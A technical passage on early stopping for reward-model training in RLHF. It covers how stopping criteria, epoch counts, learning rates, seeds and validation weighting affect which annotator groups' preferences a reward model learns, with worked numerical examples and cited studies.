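More detailed evidence on learning speed comes from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy itself on preference pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, where the margin is β times the change since training began in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one.

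Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B various personas. For each persona, the model had to answer "Yes" to 500 statements that fit it, such as one about treating people with kindness, and "No" to 500 that did not. Before training, Im and Li measured how far apart the two sets of statements lay in the model's hidden states, which they call *distinguishability*. When they trained only the last layer, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas. This was also true when they trained every weight with AdamW, even though Adam can in principle even out learning speeds. They found the same pattern in Mistral-7B.

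They also worked out what happens when a model learns several behaviours together. Let b_i be the average hidden state of the "Yes" statements for behaviour i, minus the average for the "No" statements. The first update is proportional to b̄, the average of all the b_i, and it improves behaviour i in proportion to b̄·b_i. Suppose there are two behaviours, with b₁ of length 3 and b₂ of length 1. If the vectors are perpendicular, b̄·b₁ is 4.5 and b̄·b₂ is 0.5, so the first behaviour improves nine times as fast. If they are 120 degrees apart, b̄·b₂ is −0.25, so the first update makes the second behaviour worse.

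When Im and Li trained two behaviours at once, the loss fell faster for the one with the larger product, and the difference in speed was greater when the products were further apart. This order depends on how sharply pretraining has already separated the relevant statements and, as they point out, need not match what people consider important. Their statements required only a one-word answer, though, so the experiments are quite different from comparing full responses.

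*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that models learned ordinary preference pairs in a highly consistent order across 40 DPO runs, which used four model sizes and ten subsets of the training data for each. For 300 test pairs, the researchers recorded the step at which the model first clearly separated the preferred response from the rejected one. If reward models behave the same way, stopping early would leave out much the same preferences each time, so its effects would not average out across projects.

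The order in which preferences are learned also depends on the starting model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that DPO has difficulty correcting pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly. Suppose the starting model makes the rejected response e^50 times as likely as the preferred one, which is possible for long texts because their probabilities are products over many words. With β at 0.1, the margin must exceed 5 before the order changes, so the loss on that pair must fall below 0.007. A training run could therefore reach a low average loss without reordering such pairs. Reward models do not measure scores relative to a starting model, but their starting weights can also delay a change in ranking.

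Research on neural networks in general suggests a similar order. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, summarises findings that they learn differences between class averages first, then correlations between features, and then more complex patterns. The first step of training a linear reward model likewise follows the average feature difference. But *Position* also considers a simpler possibility, that networks are just biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data. A preference for length fits both explanations, since chosen responses are longer on average and in most pairs.

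### Three groups of annotators

To isolate the effect of frequency, suppose three groups of annotators supply 89%, 10% and 1% of the pairs. The first group asks about software, the second about medicine and the third about law, and each group has its own rule for a good answer. The model has one feature for each rule. In every pair, the chosen response scores one unit higher than the rejected response on the feature for that group's rule, and the two are equal on the other features.

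The matrix M is then diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each group's entry is the average of a squared difference over all pairs. That difference is 1 for the group's own pairs and 0 for all others, so the eigenvalue equals the group's share of the data. The next table shows the model at t = 5 (in the units of the spectral filter).

| Group's share of the pairs | Fraction of its rule learned | Predicted probability of its choices |
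|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The fractions come from the least-squares approximation and the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry loss. All three groups were unanimous, yet the model gives the smallest group's preferred response a probability close to one half. It still ranks that group's pairs correctly, but only because nothing else differs between the responses. A small difference in some other feature could reverse the order.

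Groups that share features can fare worse. Suppose 90% of the pairs come from people who prefer longer answers, while the other 10% are about law and come from people who prefer shorter ones. The model has one feature for length in all answers and another for length in legal answers only. The two responses in each pair differ by one unit of length. In the least-squares approximation, the full fit gives both groups a margin of 2.

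Early in training, however, the majority increases the general weight on length, which also raises the scores of long legal answers. At t = 5, the margin on the legal pairs is −0.37, so the model ranks them all incorrectly. It corrects them only at about t = 7, once the weight on the legal feature is large enough to cancel the general one. This resembles the *WorldPM* result, where accuracy was far lower at first on pairs that went against the majority's preference for length.

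The example assumes that something in the prompt or the response shows which rule applies. If the minority asked the same questions as everyone else, a single score could not satisfy both groups, no matter how long training lasted. Community Alignment suggests that real prompts and choices can contain such information even when no one labels the groups.

### Dissent or error?

Now suppose that the people asking about law actually prefer longer answers too, but a fault in the labelling tool swapped their choices. The pairs and recorded labels are the same as before, so every checkpoint is also the same. No stopping time can therefore keep the minority's preference in the first case and discard the mistakes in the second.

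Random mistakes are different because no shared feature picks them out. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the mistakes were spread evenly over all the pairs, they would partly cancel the correct labels, and the best margin would be log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. To fit each mistake, the model would need to use weak directions that distinguish individual pairs, and early stopping can prevent this. But early stopping also suppresses sincere preferences that are rare or follow no pattern the model can detect.

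The natural defence of early stopping is that label noise is common and protection against it is worth having. There is good evidence for this, including the theorems on logistic regression with noisy labels and the drop in accuracy on held-out pairs that Verhoeven and colleagues found after two extra epochs.

That is a reason to stop somewhere, but not necessarily at the point that suits the majority. In the example of three groups with separate features, if there are 10,000 pairs and 73% agreement within each group, as among InstructGPT's annotators, each true weight is about 1. The formula then gives best stopping times of roughly 9 for the largest group, 55 for the middle one and 330 for the smallest. At t = 9, the model has learned only 9% of the smallest group's rule. Yet that group supplied 100 pairs, enough for the complete fit to estimate its weight with a standard error of about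 0.2, so noise alone does not justify ignoring it.

The calculation favours longer training because the model has only three features. A real network has enough parameters to memorise individual mistakes, so training until t = 330 could hurt everyone, including the smallest group. Developers could instead collect more pairs from small groups or give their pairs more weight, which raises the relevant eigenvalues without extending the run. The refusal pairs in *Patterning in Practice* show that reweighting a few pairs can have a large effect, but also large side effects.

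Some developers try to remove noise before training by discarding pairs where an existing reward model scores the rejected answer higher. Wang and colleagues tested this on forum data. Filtering raised accuracy on one benchmark from 60.9% to 74.4% with pairs from Quora, a question-and-answer site, but only from 72.5% to 73.5% with pairs from StackExchange. A narrow vote margin was also not a reliable sign of noise, since models trained on StackExchange answers one or two votes apart predicted human preferences about as well as models trained on answers at least 11 votes apart.

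They then trained models only on the discarded StackExchange pairs. One such model was right on 20.3% of the comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark, so reversing its choices would give 79.7%, not far below the 84% to 86% of models trained on the retained pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should treat apparent contradictions in forum data as real human preferences rather than noise.

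The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the selection method alone could produce the result. Every discarded pair has a label that contradicts the existing reward model, so training on those pairs teaches the reverse of that model's preferences, and would do so even if voters had chosen at random. The experiment does show that filtering replaces the voters' disagreements with the judgment of an earlier reward model, which Wang and colleagues also acknowledge.

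A preference pair alone does not contain enough information to tell dissent from error. Developers could ask the same person about the same pair again, since a considered preference is more likely to recur than a mistake. They could also show one prompt to several people, as Community Alignment sometimes does, and check whether those who disagree with the majority have something in common. In PRISM, pairs that were only moderately easy for the reward models, whether or not the models had trained on them, often concerned politically charged topics. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to real conflict between users, where the preferred answer depends on the person's position.

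## Rules for deciding when to stop

Developers cannot read the right stopping point off the preference pairs themselves, so they rely on a stopping criterion.

| Criterion | Checkpoint it selects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | The last one, after a preset number of passes | Anything that happens during the run |
| Lowest validation loss | The one with the lowest average loss on held-out pairs | Whether a high loss comes from wrong rankings or from overconfidence |
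| Highest validation accuracy | The one that ranks the most held-out pairs correctly | The sizes of the margins |
| Flat training loss | The first one after which the training loss barely changes | Performance on new pairs |
| Best benchmark score | The one with the highest average on a public test | Trade-offs between the qualities in the test, and every quality outside it |
| Best trained policy | The one that yields the best policy, according to some judge | Whatever the judge overlooks |

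### The dispute over a second epoch

A fixed epoch count is only as reliable as the earlier experiments it is based on, such as InstructGPT's for the one-epoch default. Malik and colleagues list the paper on Meta's Llama 2 language models (2023) among those that followed this default. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), whose method penalises inconsistent scores over the course of a response, still uses one epoch, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

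*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model with 111 billion parameters, gives the most severe account of a second epoch. Cohere found that its reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed on the second pass. The report gives no figures, so the collapse could have been in the rankings, the loss or both. Cohere now trains its reward models in two stages, first for a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on about 350,000 better ones at less than a tenth of the peak learning rate.

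Other teams train for longer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) uses two epochs. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains a reward model to score plans for undoing damage on a computer. It uses three epochs on about 1,000 pairs and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints the same way when they fine-tuned the *WorldPM* models for at least two epochs on datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs.

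Malik and colleagues chose the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of those 18 models had trained for two epochs. They note that developers who release reward models trained for several epochs do not discuss the experiments behind that choice. The average RewardBench 2 scores below come from their experiments with one starting model and one dataset of about 270,000 pairs.

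| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch raises the score at the two lower learning rates and lowers it at the highest. If the runs used the same batch size and schedule, training time is proportional to the learning rate times the number of epochs. The nine scores, in increasing order of that product, are 57.2, 60.1, 60.0, 60.0, 63.5, 61.9, 55.6, 52.9 and 49.8. They rise to a single peak and then fall, apart from a dip of 0.1. Three epochs at the lowest rate and one epoch at the middle rate have the same product, and both score 60.0.

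Part of the dispute over epochs therefore seems to be about training time. Projects with high learning rates tend to report harm from longer runs. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) used a peak rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and found overfitting beyond one epoch, which was only 155 steps. Cohere's first stage peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁵. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* trained for two epochs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. But the table has only one score per setting, and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ may make training unstable regardless of its length.

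Training time can't explain everything, because Singhal and colleagues trained for much longer without obvious harm. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 4, so one epoch on their 100,000 StackExchange pairs took about 25,000 steps. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not drop significantly even in runs of five epochs. For the models they used, they stopped training when accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

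Differences in how many weights the developers train and which measure they use also help explain the conflict. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* uses two epochs with LoRA, because validation loss levelled off during the second and did not improve in the third. It uses only one when training all the weights, which overfits more easily. The InstructGPT team saw validation loss get worse, while Singhal and colleagues saw accuracy hold steady, and both can happen in the same run.

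### When loss and accuracy disagree

Suppose a validation set has five pairs. A checkpoint ranks four of them correctly with a margin of 1 and one wrongly with a margin of −1. Its average loss is (4 × 0.31 + 1.31)/5 = 0.51. If further training triples every margin, the loss becomes (4 × 0.05 + 3.05)/5 = 0.65. Every pair keeps its order, so accuracy stays at 80%. A developer who follows validation loss would keep the first checkpoint, and one who follows accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

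*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into *calibration error*, which developers could remove by adjusting the predicted probabilities after training, and *refinement error*, which would remain. Because the two can reach their lowest points at different times, the checkpoint with the lowest total may minimise neither. The paper proposes rescaling the model's outputs after every epoch, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after rescaling, and fixing the calibration at the end. In the example, the best common size for the margins is log 4, or 1.39. Multiplying each checkpoint's scores by a suitable constant brings its margins to this size and its loss to 0.50.

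A few pairs can also dominate the average validation loss. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which validation loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a few examples had extremely large losses. A pair with a margin of −20 has a Bradley-Terry loss of 20, which adds 0.2 to the average over 100 pairs. The reward model is almost certain about such a pair, but the annotator chose the other response, either by mistake or out of real disagreement. Accuracy counts the pair as one error, however confident the model is.

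Which measure is appropriate depends on how developers will use the scores.

| Use of the reward model | What has to be right | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Which response scores highest | How often the top-scoring response is the best one |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The relative sizes of the margins | Loss after rescaling, if developers also retune β |
| Relabelling data, or filtering it by confidence | The probabilities themselves | Validation loss and calibration |

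Pairwise accuracy is only a rough guide even for best-of-N, because a model can rank most pairs correctly and still rank a bad response first out of 16. A single reward model often serves several purposes. Cohere uses its reward model for preference learning, evaluation and data filtering, so no single measure in the table would suit it.

### Patience and curves that fall twice

With *patience*, training stops once the chosen measure has gone a set number of checks without improving, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint. With *post-hoc selection*, training continues to a preset end, and the developer then chooses from all the checkpoints.

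Apicella and colleagues compared the two methods on 26 tabular datasets with small networks and on two image datasets with a larger one. For each run, they measured how far the selected checkpoint fell short of the best one on test data. No criterion was best in every case. Under post-hoc selection, choosing by the target measure, such as accuracy, often did at least as well as choosing by validation loss, but with a patience of 20 epochs it could do worse. None of these networks was a reward model, but the earlier example of majority and minority annotators shows how the same thing could happen in one.

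In the example where the two groups disagree about length, the model ranks every majority pair correctly and every minority pair wrongly from the first steps until about t = 7. Since 90% of the pairs come from the majority, validation accuracy stays at exactly 90%. Suppose the developer checks accuracy once per unit of t, with a patience of three. Training stops at t = 4, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from t = 1 because equal accuracy doesn't count as an improvement. Validation loss falls from 0.39 at t = 1 to 0.26 at t = 4, so a developer who used loss would have continued training. So would one who used accuracy but waited until t = 10 to choose a checkpoint.

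Loss can mislead a patience rule as well, since it may fall, rise and fall again. The spectral filter alone can produce this shape. In an example with 800 pairs, length has an eigenvalue of 1 and a true weight of 1, while factual accuracy has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and a true weight of 4. Another 20 directions each have an eigenvalue of 0.1, and annotators ignore them. The least-squares formula gives the following prediction errors.

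| Training time t | Prediction error | Fraction learned about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.164 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.163 | 0.39 |
| 350 | 0.110 | 0.97 |

The error first falls as the model learns about length. It rises while the model fits noise along the 20 irrelevant directions, then falls again as the model learns about accuracy. With a check every 4 units of t and a patience of three checks, training would stop at t = 16. The developer would keep the checkpoint from t = 4, which has learned 4% of what annotators think about accuracy. The run would reach the second fall only with a patience of at least 12 checks.

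Training loss can also spike after reaching a low value. This happened repeatedly under one model of human choice in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which learns rewards for a simulated delivery task. The researchers therefore kept the reward function with the lowest training loss from the whole run. They had no validation set but saw no sign of overfitting, which they attribute to their simple linear reward function. They add that a more complex one would probably need a validation set. The cause of the cycles remained unclear.

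In *WorldPM*, the training loss was falling slowly, rather than rising, before its sudden late drop. A patience rule that ignored small improvements could have ended that run before the drop. More patience reduces the risk of stopping too early in both cases, but it uses more computing time, and nobody can know in advance how much is enough.

### Stopping without a validation set

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) gives a reason to do without validation data. During the first epoch, every batch is new to the model, so the average training loss over recent batches is close to the loss on unseen data, and developers can use it in place of validation loss. With preference pairs, this works only if later batches don't repeat responses from earlier ones. The InstructGPT team's shuffled pairs did repeat them, and in such a run recent training loss would be lower than the loss on new prompts. The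 estimate also works only during the first epoch, so it can't show whether a second would help.

A flat training loss is another stopping signal that needs no held-out data. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* stops training after the loss changes by less than 10% three times in a row. It also sets a limit of 256 epochs on the smallest data source, which is rarely reached. Its agents learn simulated control tasks from both preferences and demonstrations. The reward model can easily distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, so it needs only a few epochs on them, while preferences take longer to learn.

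The stopping point under this rule depends heavily on step size. In the earlier example, a single pair has a feature difference of 1 and a weight that starts at 0. At a learning rate of 1, the loss falls by more than 10% on each of the first nine steps, and training halts after step 12 with a predicted probability of 92%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the loss by only 3.6%, and training halts after step 3 with a predicted probability of 54%. Reward training for a language model takes hundreds of small steps, so the same threshold would probably stop it almost at once, unless random variation between batches kept the loss changing.

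The paper's comparisons with other methods also suggest that no single rule suits every algorithm. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, one method ended with an average true reward of −1,130 when its reward model used a dynamic stopping point, and 150 when it trained for four epochs per round. The effect of a fixed number of epochs also varied by task. On a simulated running task, a second method scored 1,540 with eight epochs per round and −389 with one, but on the four-legged robot task the number of epochs made no clear difference.

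### Benchmarks and trained policies

To decide when to stop, a developer can use a benchmark made by someone else instead of their own held-out pairs. RewardBench 2's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores in six domains. Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct for one epoch and for two.

| Domain | 1 epoch | 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 69.1 |
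| Precise instruction following | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Mathematics | 70.5 | 64.5 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 63.2 | 76.0 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 78.4 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 47.5 | 62.4 |
| Average | 63.4 | 63.7 |

(The paper's own headings for this experiment are out of order. The labels here follow its main results, where the two-epoch scores appear again.)

The second epoch barely raises the average score. It lowers safety by about 10 points, and factuality, mathematics and instruction following by smaller amounts, while improving focus and the handling of ties. If the developer counted safety twice, the one-epoch model would win, with an average of 66.9 against 65.8. The benchmark's designers chose equal weights to compare reward models, but a developer who uses the average to decide when to stop also adopts those weights as a view of what matters. Repeatedly selecting models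 on the same benchmark can also make its scores less reliable. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and its successor agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they consider a possible sign of tuning to the older test.

Developers could instead judge each checkpoint by the policy it produces. This is the most direct test, but it takes the most compute because it requires training a policy for every checkpoint. Best-of-N sampling takes less. Wang and colleagues had *WorldPM* checkpoints choose among 256 responses to each prompt, and a language model then judged the chosen responses. For the 72-billion-parameter model, results on AlpacaEval were best after about 0.6 million training pairs, while results on Arena Hard, a similar benchmark, kept improving until about 10 million. When the reward model was tested directly on three other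 datasets, its scores levelled off at around 3 million pairs.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between AlpacaEval and Arena Hard to the judges' instructions. The Arena Hard instructions list helpfulness, relevance and concision as criteria. The AlpacaEval judge is told to pick the output that is best from a human perspective, and its results follow length closely unless they are corrected for it. As training continued, *WorldPM* chose shorter responses, which suited the Arena Hard judge better. If this explanation is right, the wording of a judge's instructions can move the best stopping point by a factor of about 17.

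Policy tests can also contradict validation loss about when to stop. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), language models learned to imitate 5,000 examples of each of four tasks. Validation loss was lowest by about two epochs, and by the eighth it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. A judge still rated the eight-epoch models as good or better. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same disagreement for models that learn to write out their reasoning. Part of the benefit there was that the models finished their answers more often, 24% of the time after one epoch and nearly 89% after 32.

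These results are a reason not to rely on validation loss alone, but they do not justify training a reward model for eight epochs. Both studies tested the text that models write, and a badly overconfident model can still write good text. In a reward model, overconfidence directly inflates the margins that policy training uses.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several small reward models for five epochs and optimised a policy against each. The models' validation losses differed slightly, but the differences did not predict which models would lead to overoptimisation. Under best-of-N, the model with the highest validation loss avoided it, while some with lower losses did not. The comparison is between separate models rather than checkpoints of one run, but it shows that validation loss on held-out pairs can fail to reveal a weakness that appears only when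 a policy is optimised against the model.

### Whose preferences set the stopping point

Validation loss is an average over people and topics, and different groups can reach their lowest loss at different times. For example, group A's loss might rise after the first epoch while group B's is still falling at the third.

| Validation loss | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
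| Group B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Average, 90% A and 10% B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Average, half A and half B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With the first mixture, the developer stops after one epoch, when the model's predictions for group B are no better than chance. With the second, the run continues to the third epoch, even though the model and training data are the same. Between the first two epochs, group A's loss rises by 0.02 and group B's falls by 0.09, so the second epoch lowers the average loss whenever group B supplies more than 18% of the validation pairs. Each group's influence on the stopping point is its share of the validation set times the rate at which its loss is changing.

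Developers usually hold out a random part of the training data for validation, so a group that makes up a small share of the training set makes up about the same share of the validation set. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* held out 1% of its data, or about 4,000 of 400,000 pairs. A group that supplied 1% of the data would have about 40 of those 4,000 pairs. A group with the same share of the data in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* would have about one of the 113 validation pairs.

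Early stopping can leave a small group's rule only partly learned even if the validation set is large enough to remove all chance variation. In the earlier example of three groups with separate rules and 10,000 training pairs, the smallest group supplies 1% of the pairs. Between t = 55 and t = 326, the share of that group's rule that the model has learned rises from 42% to 96%, while the average validation loss falls by less than 0.0005. Minimizing the average loss would in principle mean training until about t = 326, but almost any practical stopping rule would end training earlier because the loss curve looks flat.

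The way developers split the data also affects when training stops. If they hold out random pairs, each annotator is likely to appear on both sides of the split, so learning an individual's habits lowers the validation loss and training runs longer. The resulting stopping point favours the annotators already in the data. If developers hold out whole people, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, learning those habits doesn't lower the validation loss, and the stopping point favours similar people who are not in the data.

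Someone could object that held-out prediction is a neutral standard. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so it rewards accurate predictions about everyone. Random sampling gives each pair the same chance of selection, so the developer doesn't have to say whose views matter. Any other weighting would bring in the developer's opinions and could be adjusted to produce a convenient answer.

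This is a good reason to use held-out pairs, but treating pairs equally doesn't mean treating people equally. Someone who labelled 200 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labelled 20, and a topic counts in proportion to how often the prompts raised it. Those proportions depend on recruitment, budgets and which prompts were available. The loss would favour a checkpoint that predicted everyone's preferences accurately if there were one, but stopping means choosing among checkpoints that are accurate about different people.

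The labels also depend on how developers collect them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare the paths of a vehicle in a simple game. They changed the answers by training the participants or, in some cases, just by rewording the question, without trying to change what the participants valued. They cite research suggesting that judgments collected for RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. Survey researchers commonly reweight their samples to match the population they want to describe. A developer who leaves a validation set unweighted has also chosen a population, the people who supplied the pairs.

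Weighting every group equally is not automatically fairer, because the result depends on how developers define the groups, and it can let a few noisy labels strongly affect when training ends. A more modest step is to plot a separate validation curve for each group or topic identified in the data. If the curves reach their lowest points at the same time, the weighting hardly matters. Otherwise, the developer can see who would gain or lose from each additional epoch, and has to decide between them openly.

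## Whether a second run would give the same reward model

If a developer trains a reward model, applies a stopping criterion, and then repeats the procedure with a new random seed, the criterion may select a different step and the selected model may differ in accuracy. Even if the two models are equally accurate, they may rank new responses differently.

Training for a fixed number of epochs always stops at the same step, but accuracy can still vary between runs. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, which presumably differ only in seed. On RewardBench 2, one pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9. These gaps are larger than the 0.3 points that the Qwen-based model gained from a second epoch, so that gain could easily be chance. At the lowest and highest learning rates, the second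 epoch changed the score by about three points, which is harder to attribute to the seed.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal rankings either. Two models that each rank 70% of pairs correctly could agree on every pair, or on as few as 40% if they make their mistakes on different pairs. Models with the same overall score can also differ on particular kinds of question. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, compares policies trained on preferences with different seeds. Two runs of one method both scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on questions about sequences of four events. With another method, the gap on those questions was 6.5 points, or 13 answers out of 200.

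Conversely, if training has almost stopped changing the order of the scores, the criterion can select steps that are far apart and still yield models with nearly identical rankings.

### What the seed changes

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the seed determines the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In the linear theory, a run stopped at time t keeps a fraction e^(−ts) of its starting weight along each direction, so two runs on the same data with different starting weights still differ by that fraction of their initial difference. In the three-direction example at t = 10, the fraction is 0.00005 for length, 0.37 for tone and 0.90 for factual accuracy. The two models would agree about length, but their weights on accuracy would still depend heavily on the random start.

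Data order has the opposite pattern, mattering most along strong directions. In a single pass at a constant learning rate, the first batch has about e^(−ts) times as much influence on the final weight as the last. Order hardly matters along weak directions, where every batch counts almost equally, but along strong directions later batches largely overwrite the effect of earlier ones. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run reduces this effect, because no small group of batches can then move the weights far.

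Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, come close to isolating the effect of the starting weights. They trained a reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a language model with about 2 billion weights, then froze everything except the scoring layer and trained ten scoring layers in parallel for half an epoch. All ten saw the same pairs in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. The table gives the variance across the ten for a typical test pair.

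| Test pairs | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels much of the variation in scores. The linear theory predicts this, because training never changes the weights on features that both responses always share. The standard deviation of the margin is about 1.2 for chat, enough to multiply the predicted odds by 3.2, but only about 0.1 for reasoning. We can't tell from these figures how often the ten models disagree about which response is better. A standard deviation of 1.2 would reverse many pairs with an average margin of 0.5 but almost none with an average margin of 5.

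With a frozen network, the Bradley-Terry loss generally has a single minimum if the pairs differ along every direction and no set of weights ranks them all correctly. With about 50,000 pairs and 2,048 weights per scoring layer, both conditions probably hold. If so, all ten layers would reach the same weights with enough training, and they disagree because training stopped early. But when the whole network is trained, different seeds can lead to different solutions even after a complete fit. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) appears to describe the same ten scoring layers, so it is not an independent replication.

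### Why "one epoch" does not transfer

A developer who repeats someone else's work also has to reproduce the amount of training, which an epoch count doesn't specify. With 100,000 pairs in batches of 64, one epoch takes about 1,563 steps. Multiplying by a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ gives a training time of about 0.0156. The table starts from these settings and changes one at a time.

| One epoch with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ | Steps | Training time t |
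|---|---|---|
| 100,000 pairs, batches of 64, constant rate | 1,563 | 0.0156 |
| The same, but the rate falls linearly to zero | 1,563 | 0.0078 |
| 100,000 pairs, batches of 256, constant rate | 391 | 0.0039 |
| 20,000 pairs, batches of 64, constant rate | 313 | 0.0031 |

These sums are only a rough guide under Adam. Adam rescales each gradient by an amount that depends partly on how noisy the gradients are, and so on the batch size, so two runs with the same t can move the weights by different amounts. Fresh data can also matter more than training time, as it did in *WorldPM*.

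A warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, can matter a great deal in a short run. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained reward models on about 22,000 pairs of assistant responses, in batches of 64, with a warm-up of 500 steps. One epoch of that data takes 344 steps, so a developer who applied the one-epoch convention to this set-up would stop before the learning rate reached its full value.

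The planned length of a run matters even when training ends early. Banerjee and colleagues trained a second group of reward models on a cosine learning-rate schedule planned for 20 epochs, stopped at epoch 11 and kept the checkpoint from epoch 7. If the schedule was set to reach zero at epoch 20, the learning rate at epoch 7 was still 73% of its peak. Someone who read "seven epochs" and planned a seven-epoch run would have a rate of zero by then, and the learning rate summed over those epochs would be only 55% as large.

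The network's design can also change the number of epochs needed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained separate reward models for three epochs, following earlier work, but found that one epoch was enough for several scoring layers on a shared network.

### How noise affects the choice of checkpoint

A stopping criterion based on validation data depends on which pairs the developer held out. With 1,000 validation pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs that both checkpoints get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If only one checkpoint is right on 4% of the pairs, that difference has a standard error of about √(0.04 / 1,000), or 0.6 points.

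That is often larger than the accuracy difference a developer uses to choose between checkpoints. If the later checkpoint is truly 0.2 points better, it will still score lower than the earlier one about 35% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 40,000 validation pairs, nearly as many as Banerjee and colleagues used to train their first group of models. Their second group of models had 485 validation pairs and an average accuracy of 58.6%, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. They stopped after eight evaluations without improvement. Unless accuracy peaked sharply at epoch 7, a different sample of 485 pairs could easily have led them to keep another checkpoint.

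Checking more often makes it easier to catch a good checkpoint, but also raises the chance of picking one that scored well by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently, with the same 0.6-point standard error for the difference between any two. The highest measured accuracy will then be, on average, about 0.7 points above the group's mean. Neighbouring checkpoints usually make similar mistakes, so the real effect of adding checks is smaller than this.

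The clearest measurement of this effect comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from reward models. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 runs on mathematics and commonsense questions. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points on the test questions. They repeatedly split these questions in half and picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other.

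A separate analysis of 60 mathematics runs used validation data that did not overlap with the test questions. Raising the number of validation examples from 32 to about 310 improved the accuracy of the selected checkpoint by 0.32 points. Selecting by accuracy did 0.71 points better than selecting by validation loss, but only 0.01 points better than keeping the final checkpoint, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Chang and colleagues treat the comparison with the final checkpoint as unresolved, since a small gain or loss remains possible.

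The calculation of selection noise applies equally to reward models, but the argument for keeping the final checkpoint may not. In the RewardBench 2 experiments at the highest learning rate, the score fell by nearly six points between the first epoch and the third, too large a drop to ignore. The advantage of accuracy over loss may not transfer either. In supervised fine-tuning, validation loss measures how well a model predicts a given text, while accuracy measures whether the answers it writes are correct. For a reward model, both are calculated from the same margins.

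Other work on fine-tuning shows that a new seed can change the preferred setting. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) first found that errors fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as training data increased. The trend disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with three new seeds, and the best amount of data was different for each of them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. A larger validation set would not remove that variation.

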